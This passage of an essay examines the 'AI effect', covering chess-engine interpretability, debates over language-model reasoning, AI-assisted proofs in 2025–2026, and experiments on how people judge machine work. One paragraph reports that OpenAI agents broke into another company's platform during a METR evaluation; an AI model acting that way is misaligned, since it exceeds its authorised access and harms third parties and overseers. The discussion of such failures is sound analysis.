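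This definition is less evasive than Chung-Jen Tan's, under which no program that its makers understood could be AI. Learning is a real difference in method, and whether a machine learns doesn't depend on whether it wins. But Haenlein and Kaplan applied their definition badly. Deep Blue chose its moves mainly by search, not by if-then rules, and Gerald Tesauro had used neural networks to help tune its evaluation. AlphaZero's network was fixed by the time it played Stockfish, so it adapted to its opponent no more than Deep Blue had adapted to Kasparov. Haenlein and Kaplan also went from an accurate claim about method to the conclusion that Deep Blue was never AI, using a definition that excludes most of what AI researchers did in the field's first decades.

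Other critics, such as Oren Etzioni, did not think AlphaGo counted either. For Krašovec, the characteristic modern case of the AI effect is the belittling of AlphaGo since 2016, in which critics argue that the program is not intelligent because it is not sentient. That argument is about understanding, so no result on a Go board could refute it.

The claim that the machine could play only one game was still true of each trained program, but no longer of the training method. DeepMind used the same algorithm for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but trained a separate copy for each, and the chess copy could not play Go. If someone changed how pawns move, as in Murray Campbell's example, a chess-trained AlphaZero would presumably play badly too. But its makers could enter the new rule and retrain it within hours, without a grandmaster spending months correcting its mistakes. AlphaZero can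 therefore be called narrow or general, depending on whether one means the trained player or the procedure that produced it.

### Strong chess without search

A natural redescription of these systems is that the network recognises patterns and the search does the thinking. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play chess without search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, spending a twentieth of a second on each, which gave 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained a network with 270 million adjustable numbers to predict these estimates. To play, the network scores each legal move once and picks the best. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so the network considers fewer possibilities than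 de Groot's master did.

In fast games against people on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. The ratings below come from a tournament between programs and are on a different scale. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design.

| Player | Searches during play | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained by Ruoss and colleagues | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
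| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, at the setting used for training | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

"Brute force" does not describe a player that never looks past its next move. "Lookup" does not fit either, since only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions were in the training data, and almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that such networks can approximate general algorithms and are more than "'mere' statistical pattern recognizers". But all the training estimates came from Stockfish's searches, so the network's play depends heavily on search done in advance. Searching during play also still helps, adding more than 400 points to both AlphaZero and Leela.

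When several moves all looked certain to win, the network could switch between plans and never finish the game, because it had no memory of its last move and could not tell a quick win from a slow one. The researchers had to let Stockfish choose the move in such positions. A player that understood what winning meant would hardly need this help, so the weakness is some evidence that the network did not understand the game, at least if understanding includes being able to carry out a plan.

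### Evidence of look-ahead inside a network

A network that doesn't search might still work out future moves internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), including Stuart Russell, looked for this in the policy network of the chess engine Leela, with the engine's search switched off. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version did not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

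The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could interfere with one square at a time. They replaced its numbers with those from a slightly altered position and measured how far the probability Leela gave to the right first move fell. Interfering with the square where a piece would land two moves later, h4 in the example, cut the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13. Leaving aside the square of the first move and the square changed in the altered position, the most influential other square in each puzzle cut the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

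The team also trained a simple program to read the third move of the solution, White's second, from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for an untrained copy of Leela.

Jenner and colleagues' finding that Leela's network looks ahead is good evidence against the claim that such a network only matches the current position to familiar patterns. The evidence is limited to hard puzzles that Leela solved, and they did not test whether the network compares several lines, as a search does. The look-ahead developed in training, without anyone programming it, because it helped to predict good moves.

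*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studies cases where the look-ahead works but Leela still plays the wrong move. The network processes a position in layers, and the researchers read off the move it favoured after each one. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer gave the right move but the final output did not. Most of the lost solutions involved sacrificing a piece, and nearly half of them led to checkmate. The later layers favoured safer play. When the researchers pushed the network away from this, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had been getting wrong.

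The makers had set a sound training target, which gave almost all its weight to the right move in these positions, but the network still learned a tendency toward caution that overrode it. In chess this loses a few games, but it also bears on the control claim because it shows that a machine's makers may need an investigation to find out why it doesn't do what they trained it to do.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

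Some of what these networks learn is familiar to people. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, detected ideas such as control of the centre in a grandmaster-level network with 270 million parameters, with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in its deeper ones. The method claim may therefore be truer of some layers than of others.

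*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that one component of Maia-3, a small chess network, suppresses aimless knight moves.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess ideas that people did not already have. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected, to find simple patterns in the network's internal numbers that were stronger in the chosen lines. They kept a pattern only if it helped another network to learn and contained something missing from human games. In one example, AlphaZero, playing White, passes up a natural attack on a weakened king, moves its queen back and regroups on the other side of the board. This slow plan is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

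Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these ideas, before and after studying AlphaZero's moves. Schut and colleagues report that the grandmasters seemed to get better at finding AlphaZero's moves, and that their comments showed they understood the plans behind them. But the group was very small, and some of the gain may have come from practice with that kind of puzzle.

If the result holds up, AlphaZero's advantage over people came partly from knowledge that a person can learn, and not just from speed. That counts against the claim that its method was calculation alone. It also partly answers Hofstadter's "so what?" about Deep Blue, since people could learn something from the machine about chess, if not about how they think. It doesn't affect Searle's claim about understanding, because he could say that the grandmasters understood the ideas and AlphaZero did not. Rodney Brooks's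 complaint that chess programs cannot explain their moves also stands, since the researchers had to extract the ideas from AlphaZero and teach them by example.

Knowledge of this kind makes the control claim harder to defend, because the makers of AlphaZero did not know what it had learned until they investigated. Ruoss and colleagues gave two reasons for not worrying about their own network: chess is a closed domain with little effect on the real world, and a network trained to copy Stockfish is unlikely to become much better than Stockfish, so it should not suddenly acquire unknown abilities. Only the first reason applies to AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself and did not copy an engine whose strength could limit its own.

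## Language models and AI mathematics: the same descriptions applied to general systems, 2021 to 2026

AlphaZero's makers had to train a separate copy for each game. A large language model is a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. A single trained copy can write an essay, translate a letter and attempt a proof. Critics still described these systems much as earlier critics had described Deep Blue and Watson. Mathematics is an unusually good test of such descriptions, because mathematicians can check whether a proof is correct and whether someone had already published it.

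### Parrots and autocomplete

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) supplied the best-known description in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They wrote that a language model stitches together sequences of words from its training text according to probabilities, "but without any reference to meaning", and called such a system a stochastic parrot. (Stochastic means involving chance.)

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) argued that language models have no access to meaning, because a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, and the training text contains only the forms. The paper concluded that a language model's output cannot express an intention or rest on a model of the world or of the reader's state of mind. It argued that readers find the text coherent anyway because they are so used to working out what a speaker means that they do it even when there is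 no speaker. It also cited experiments showing that models relied on accidental cues to do well on tests of language understanding.

This argument resembles Searle's Chinese Room but is narrower, since it concerns what a machine can learn from text, whereas Searle's covers every program. Part of it can also be tested. Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it has a model of the world, because they can't determine this in advance from the training data. Training can produce abilities that the makers never specified, such as the look-ahead in Leela's chess network, though that example proves nothing about language models.

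People also dismissed early language models as "autocomplete on steroids", as The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* recalls. Phone autocomplete also predicts the next word, so the comparison correctly describes what developers train the network to do, but it explains much less about how the network does it. A program could complete "47 × 86 =" because it had memorised 4,042. But there are nearly 10^20 pairs of ten-digit numbers, too many to memorise, so a program that reliably gives their products must be multiplying in some way. The comparison also leaves out the further training that developers have since given many models, which rewards correct answers.

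Bender, Gebru and colleagues thought that a language model could be a parrot and still do harm. They warned that extremists could use such models to fill recruitment boards with convincing posts, and that attackers could extract personal information from the training data. They also described the arrest of a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Facebook greeting, "good morning", into "attack them" in Hebrew. In their view, much of the danger came from fluent text that nobody had meant and nobody was accountable for. Like Krauthammer in 1997, they denied that the machine understood anything but still expected trouble, in their case from how people would use it.

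The linguist Emily Bender restated the case five years later in an encyclopedia article, *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026). She accepts that today's chatbots are more complex than ELIZA but says that they are still "only manipulating linguistic form". She calls the result a parlor trick that works because people cannot help imagining a mind behind the words. She also quotes a 2022 tweet by OpenAI's Sam Altman, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u", which redescribes people much as Dennett had redescribed Kasparov. The tweet is a weak argument because it gives no reason to think that people work this way.

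Bender also cites an 1843 letter in which the mathematician Ada Lovelace discussed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage. Lovelace wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate any thing" and could only help people with what they already knew. This was a fair description of Babbage's machine, but applied to a language model, it implies that the model will not discover new mathematics.

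### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 a team at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which many people took as proof of the parrot view. The study tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and eight need 255. The model had to list every move, and a single wrong one counted as failure.

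Shojaee and colleagues found that ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles. Reasoning models did better on harder ones, but beyond a certain puzzle size both kinds failed almost every time. Close to that point, the reasoning models wrote out less of their reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the solution method did not help. The researchers suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

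Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. One puzzle was to get pairs of actors and agents across a river, and the Apple team had included versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Those versions have no solution, so the models could not have succeeded. Lawsen also objected that long solutions exceeded the limit of 64,000 tokens (pieces of words). At roughly 10 tokens per move, a full solution for 15 disks would take about 328,000. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, several models wrote one that worked, though there were too few trials for firm statistics.

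The objection about the river puzzle was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible versions from their revised paper. But the length limit cannot explain why models failed at eight disks, where the full answer takes only about 2,550 tokens. The models typically made about 40 moves before their first wrong one.

Small slips explain this better. If a model gets each token right 99.9 per cent of the time, it will produce all 2,550 correctly in about 8 per cent of attempts (0.999^2550). A person who knew the method might also slip while writing out 255 moves. Shojaee and colleagues found that one model still failed when they removed the randomness from its choice of words, but a model can make mistakes without randomness. The models' failures are good evidence that they were unreliable at long, exact procedures, but much weaker evidence that they could not reason.

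Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even when asked for only a few moves at a time, the model began to fail at about eight disks, so the length of the answer was not the whole problem. On solvable river puzzles, it managed 100 pairs with a boat for four. It also had little trouble with the small versions that used a boat for two. The Apple team had seen another model fail on three pairs, usually by the fourth move, so that failure was evidently not common to all language models.

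Dellibarda Varela and colleagues concluded that reasoning models are "stochastic, RL-tuned searchers" in a space of possibilities that people barely understand, where RL is reinforcement learning, the training that rewards correct answers. Researchers were again describing AI as search, 28 years after Deep Blue, although nobody had written a search routine for these systems. The description may be a good one, but the team inferred it from the models' answers and did not look inside the network.

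Critics asked why the Apple team had not allowed the models to write a program or use other tools. Shojaee and colleagues answered that a system can use tools well without any real comprehension, as Searle's Chinese Room argument illustrates. But that argument applies just as much to a system that solves the puzzle unaided, so if the team accepts it, even a perfect score on their own test would not show comprehension.

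### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

Early in 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in Nature that current language models already have general intelligence. The four work in philosophy, linguistics and computing at the University of California, San Diego. They define general intelligence as strong performance (depth) across many areas (breadth), such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. They say it does not require perfection, a human way of working or a body. They think it unfair to demand that a machine be able to do everything, since no single person can.

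They then sort the evidence into three levels. The first is ordinary conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. The four thought the best models had reached the first two levels. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that people are "no longer alone in the space of general intelligence".

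Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* described a language model as "a dense set of numerical rules" for moving words towards plausible neighbours. McDermott had answered this kind of objection in 1997 by arguing that any full explanation of intelligence must end in steps that require no intelligence.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus made better arguments in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, pointing out that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the birds could do it even with new pictures, but nobody concluded that pigeons could reason flexibly. In a study of how people and language models rate news sources, the two often reached the same verdict, but when there was little evidence, people tended to withhold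 judgement while the models gave confident answers.

The news study is the most useful part of their case because it found a difference that could matter to anyone relying on the ratings. Their general complaint, that Chen and colleagues look only at behaviour, is harder to defend because the definition of intelligence the critics favour, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, is also about behaviour. Under that definition, a machine that achieved enough goals would count as intelligent whatever process it used.

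Chen and colleagues also considered a version of the parrot objection. This version holds that models only recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on truly new problems, of which mathematicians had many.

### When "lookup" was correct

The 20th-century mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that records which are still open. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, then posted that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder noted that the post made it sound as if GPT-5 had produced the proofs itself.

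GPT-5 had in fact found papers in which people had already solved the problems. Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. "Open" on Bloom's site meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post. Marcus quotes a clarification by one of the people who had publicised the finds, who wrote that they were about AI helping researchers to navigate existing work, not discovering new results.

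"Lookup" was therefore the right word for what GPT-5 had done, and more accurate than it had been for Watson, which had to weigh evidence for about a hundred candidate answers. GPT-5 had supplied references to other people's papers, which was useful because the person who kept the list had missed them. It was Weil who presented them as new solutions, so some critics went too far, including Olson (2025), who wrote in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own".

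Language models later produced real solutions. Physics World reports that one solved Erdős problem 1196 when prompted directly. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accepted that models had solved some open Erdős problems, but said the results mainly showed an ability to "search, recombine, and iterate over existing techniques". They added that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had tried them. Both points were reasonable at the time, and the second implied that solving a famous problem on which many good mathematicians had failed would be more impressive.

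### The results of 2026

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

On July 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that the Jacobian conjecture was false. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one set of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian is a quantity that can be worked out at every point, and if it is never zero, the map sends neighbouring points to different places. According to the conjecture, such a map never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart they are. Anthropic's language model Claude Fable helped to find this counterexample,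 which turns x, y and z into u, v and w:

u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can check this by hand. At the second point, 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, so u = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and v and w are both 0.

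The mathematician Terence Tao discussed the example in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. For the Jacobian of such a map to be constant, about 1,300 coefficients have to cancel out, but a polynomial of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thought the map "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". The number of possible maps supports this. When the map is multiplied out, its largest coefficient is 12. Three polynomials with 120 coefficients each, all whole numbers between −12 and 12, give 25^360 possible maps, or about 10^503, which is far more than Shannon's 10^120 chess games.

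This rules out blind trial and error, but not a selective search guided by knowledge of algebra. Tao's post shows what that knowledge might be. A typical cubic expression is the product of three linear factors, so there are three ways to split it into one linear factor and one quadratic. Multiplying the two parts gives the same cubic each time, which is why three points can have the same destination. Tao still had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for one step, which reduces this construction to three ordinary coordinates.

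People worked out this account afterwards, so it does not show how Fable found the counterexample. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complained that AI systems do not explain their answers. They could explain which terms appear in the map, but not the coefficients. "Search" may turn out to be a fair name for part of what the model did, but "lookup" is not, because there was no known counterexample to look up.

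Mathematicians treated the result as a real discovery. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) checked it independently by computer. The paper also recorded that Alpöge had credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question, and Fable with work leading to the map. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from Alpöge's casual announcement, and says that it had mathematicians "rethinking AI". Neither the paper nor the article called the result mere search.

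Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* came closest to the AI effect. Its writer, a mathematician who had once set the problem as homework, regrets the loss of "a beautiful conjecture" and expects further adjustments as machines solve things that people have "ranked high". It would be the AI effect if mathematicians began to rank such problems lower only because machines had solved them, but the writer does not say that they should.

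Krašovec had argued in 2025 that the better AI performs, the less recognition people give it. The reception of the Jacobian result does not fit that claim well. But mathematicians may be a special case, because they could check the answer themselves and did not have to worry that fluent writing had fooled them.

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent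 Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

These results refute the prediction that language models must fail on truly new problems. They also show that Lovelace's description of the Analytical Engine does not apply to these models. Chen and colleagues had not said that any model had reached the third level they described, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a strong candidate for it.

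Critics can still say that the models only recombined existing techniques, though this does not by itself distinguish the models from human mathematicians, who also build proofs largely out of existing techniques. By the standard applied to Hofstadter's change of mind about chess, the criticism would become a fair test if critics said beforehand what sort of proof would count as more than recombination. The claim that the models understand nothing never depended on what they could prove, so their proofs do not affect it.

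### Breadth and control

In her 2026 article, Bender also argues that companies use the term AI to lump together programs for chess, protein folding, translation and conversation, so that customers imagine one flexible machine, when these are "all separate systems" and "all purpose-built". That description fits AlphaZero and specialised protein programs, but not language models, which Bender herself says can produce plausible imitations of language use across many domains. The models behind the Erdős finds and the Jacobian counterexample were general models that people also use for ordinary writing. Their abilities are still uneven, and Bloom told Physics World that AI seemed much better at some types of mathematics than others.

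The control claim has held up no better. Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform", which assumes that its makers know how it will carry out the order. Bergen said that researchers had built highly capable language models without understanding why they had succeeded. Bender finds such talk of mystery "quite suspect" because she thinks it makes the programs sound more impressive than they are. It can have that effect, but Murray Campbell could not always explain Deep Blue's moves even though he had helped to write the program, and the developers of a language model do not write its rules.

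Bender's own worry is that people will give control to AI systems voluntarily. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister announced that a chatbot called Diella would become a cabinet minister and decide on public contracts. Bender argues that officials who hand over such judgements are avoiding a duty that voters gave them. This danger would exist even if the chatbot always behaved as expected.

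Danks was instead concerned that developers were building systems that could affect the world without a person in between. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents had broken into another company's platform during an evaluation. The break-in was a failure of control, but it is not evidence that the agents understood what they were doing or were conscious. Searle argued in 2014 that computers could not turn on people by themselves because they had no real motives. He could still say that these agents had none, but the company would have had to deal with the same break-in whether or not they had motives.

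## Experiments on whether people redefine intelligence when machines advance

Searle, Brooks and Krauthammer all chose to write about AI, so their reactions may not be typical. In an experiment, researchers can randomly assign ordinary people to read different texts and then ask them all the same questions.

### What people consider essential to being human

In 2023 Santoro and Monin of Stanford University published *The AI Effect* in the Journal of Experimental Social Psychology. It reports five studies with a total of 5,111 participants. The idea came to them when AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. They told Simmons (2023) for *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* that people discussing the news often sounded defensive and turned to what AI could not yet do.

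The researchers listed 20 human attributes. Ten were abilities that people share with AI, such as doing computations, using logic, using language and recognising faces. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs, being moral and feeling love. A survey of 200 people broadly confirmed the division. Respondents rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, but by much less on the shared ones. They rated humans higher even at doing computations, which calculators do better than anyone, so the ratings may partly reflect loyalty to humans.

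In the main experiment, about 400 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and about 400 read one on the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings. Santoro and Monin ran further experiments to test other explanations, such as participants guessing what the researchers wanted. In one, they just told people that AI was improving. Monin told Simmons that the ratings rose every time.

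An experiment with 400 people in each group has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as a fifth of a standard deviation. The repeated result is therefore good evidence that the shift is real, but not that it is large.

Santoro and Monin also predicted that people would downgrade the attributes they share with AI, but they didn't. Participants who had read about AI rated logic as just as essential to being human as other participants did. This result matters because the AI effect mainly involves downgrading abilities that machines acquire, as when Hofstadter decided in 1996 that chess didn't require thought.

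The participants rated how essential traits such as love are to being human, not what counts as intelligence. Someone can decide that love is more essential than they had thought without thinking any less of a chess program. The comparison groups read about something other than AI, or read nothing. Any article about AI invites readers to compare people with machines, so a stricter test would include an article about AI research that had stalled. Santoro and Monin also collected their data before ChatGPT made language models familiar.

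Nobody appears to have published a direct replication. The closest follow-up is *Moving the Goal Posts*, a preprint about art. After ChatGPT's release, people writing in Reddit art forums and reviewers on the website Artnet gave more weight to criteria that do not apply to AI. In an experiment, people who had first evaluated an AI-made sculpture also gave such criteria more weight when they then rated a sculpture made by a person. People's criteria did change, though the change may be as reasonable as no longer judging job applicants by their spelling.

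In other experiments, machines have made people see humans as less special. A blog post by the developmental psychologist pilyoung, *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, describes one in which people answered questions before and after reading a language model's responses. Afterwards they thought the abilities to act and to feel were less unique to humans. *AI-induced dehumanization* found that machines with social and emotional skills made people see other humans as less human and treat them worse. The effect reversed when the machine had abilities that no person has. Deep Blue's search speed was such an ability, but a chatbot's conversation is not, so the reaction to Deep Blue may be a poor guide to how people react to language models.

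### The same work with a different label

A larger group of experiments tests whether people give a machine less credit than a person for the same work. The researchers show all participants the same text or picture and change only what they say about who made it.

*Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) asked 556 people to compare passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in many styles, with versions by the language model GPT-4. Some people saw no labels, some saw correct labels for the human and AI texts, and some saw those labels swapped. The labels shifted preferences towards the text labelled as human by 13.7 percentage points, a small effect. Among 13 AI models that judged the passages, the shift was 34.3 points. The models presumably picked up this bias from human writing, which suggests that people could also learn it from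 each other without feeling threatened by AI.

Rating the same work lower when it is credited to an AI can be fair. In *Assessing Emotion and Sensitivity of AI Artwork*, people reported less emotion when they believed an AI was the artist (3.17 against 4.09, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation). The gap was twice as large, 0.68 of a standard deviation, when they rated the artist's sensitivity. Anyone who thinks programs have no feelings should give a program a low score for sensitivity, however good the picture is. *Beyond ethics and aesthetics* argues that people judge art partly by the human effort and intention they infer behind it. Teachers do something similar when they give less credit for a correct answer that a student copied.

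That defence doesn't work for qualities a reader can check on the page. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which 3,590 people judged writing either as art or for objective qualities such as coherence and logic. Both groups marked it down when they believed a computer had written it. Who wrote a text doesn't change how coherent it is, although a reader who expects mistakes may look harder for them. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* reports that people devalued art with an AI label even when they said they could not tell it from human art.

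The label can also affect what people do. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) showed the same public health slogans to 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people. Those who believed an AI had written the slogans found the task slightly less meaningful and were 13 per cent less likely to contribute a slogan of their own.

But the penalty is not universal. Messingschlager and Appel (2023), in *Mind ascribed to AI and the appreciation of AI-generated art*, cite earlier studies that found the penalty and others that did not. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), researchers expected an AI label to lower people's ratings of relationship advice, but participants preferred the advice an AI had actually written, whichever label it carried. Kleinert et al. (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging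 interactions*, found that the AI was better than humans at establishing closeness only when participants believed it was human.

These studies show that many people give a machine less credit than a person for the same work. But the AI effect is a change over time, and none of the studies compared people's opinions of a task before and after machines learned to do it.

### Explaining how the machine works

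Critics of Deep Blue and Watson usually explained how the machines worked and expected the explanation to lower readers' opinion of them. Two experiments come close to testing whether such explanations have that effect.

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) showed 470 Americans without specialist knowledge one of three five-minute videos about language models, or no video. One video presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described what they are good for, and the third presented them as possible companions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or having intentions.

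The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else, but the machine video did not lower ratings. Ratings for emotional capacities were already near the bottom of the scale and had little room to fall, but the average for cognitive capacities was above 4. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern nine months later with 604 new participants.

In *Transparency Enhances Positive Perceptions of Social Artificial Intelligence*, Xu, Bradford and Garg (2023) showed 914 people conversations between a user and Neo, an invented chatbot, and explained to some of them how Neo worked. They had predicted that the explanation would make Neo seem less intelligent, but people who received it rated Neo's social intelligence slightly higher, at about 3.21 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.13 without it. Another group, who believed Neo was a person, gave the same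 words the lowest average rating, 3.06, apparently because people expect more tact from a human friend than from a chatbot.

But the explanation participants were given was that Neo "understands language" because it was trained on a huge amount of text, and that it could decode emotions. This was hardly the kind of redescription Deep Blue received. More than half the participants also had jobs related to computing or AI.

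Xu and colleagues cite two studies of children with the opposite result. In one, eight- and nine-year-olds saw a robot as less of an agent after researchers told them that it lacked human psychological capacities. In the other, students who had programmed AI considered it less socially intelligent. Xu and colleagues suggest that describing a machine's limits makes it look worse, whereas describing a sophisticated mechanism may make it look better. If so, Searle's readers may have been persuaded by his statement that Deep Blue understood nothing, rather than by an explanation of how it chose its moves. Researchers could test this by giving some people only a description of the mechanism, some only a statement that the machine understands nothing, and some both.

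Neither experiment is a good test of Turing's idea that people stop seeing intelligence in something once they can explain *and predict* its behaviour, because nobody can predict a language model's answers after watching a five-minute video. Long use may make the answers easier to predict. Chen and colleagues found that the average rating for five cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 to 5.22 between November 2024 and August 2025, even though the models had improved. They suggest that ratings fell because people had become more familiar with the technology. That would fit Turing's account, but they had also screened the later participants slightly differently.

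### Crediting machines with too much

People also make the opposite mistake of attributing too much to machines, as the ELIZA effect shows, although how often depends on what researchers ask. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 entities and, on average, judged ChatGPT as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. Yet they considered a self-driving Tesla as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) cites experiments in which people attributed conscious experience to language models. These findings are compatible because a low average can include a minority who believe the machine feels a good deal.

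*Human Learning about AI* (2024) describes a more practical error. People assumed that maths problems hard for humans would also be hard for ChatGPT, even though the researchers had chosen problems for which this was not true. Many kept the assumption after seeing plenty of evidence against it. Brooks had warned against this kind of mistake. When the researchers made the AI seem less human, fewer people relied on it where they shouldn't have, so describing a machine plainly as a machine can correct a mistake.

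### Telling the causes apart

Psychologists and critics have offered three main explanations for why people might downgrade a task after a machine masters it. People may want to protect what makes humans distinctive. They may lose respect for any performance once they know how it works. Or they may have learned that the task doesn't require the ability they thought it did.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by having people learn the rules of an unfamiliar puzzle game and rate how much intelligence it takes. One group would learn only the rules, while the others would also hear about a winner. The table shows how the other groups' ratings should differ from the first group's under each explanation.

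| What people hear | Protecting distinctiveness | Loss of mystery | Learning about the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine won, by an unknown method | Lower | Same | Same |
| A machine won by planning ahead, with the method fully explained | Lower | Lower | Same |
| A person won with a memorised trick, fully explained | Same | Lower | Lower |

It is important to include a person who wins by rote, because most experiments change only whether a human or a machine does the task. If people decide the game takes less intelligence after that person wins, and do so just as much as after a machine wins, they are reacting to the method. Participants may have several motives at once, but the sizes of the differences between conditions would show which mattered most.

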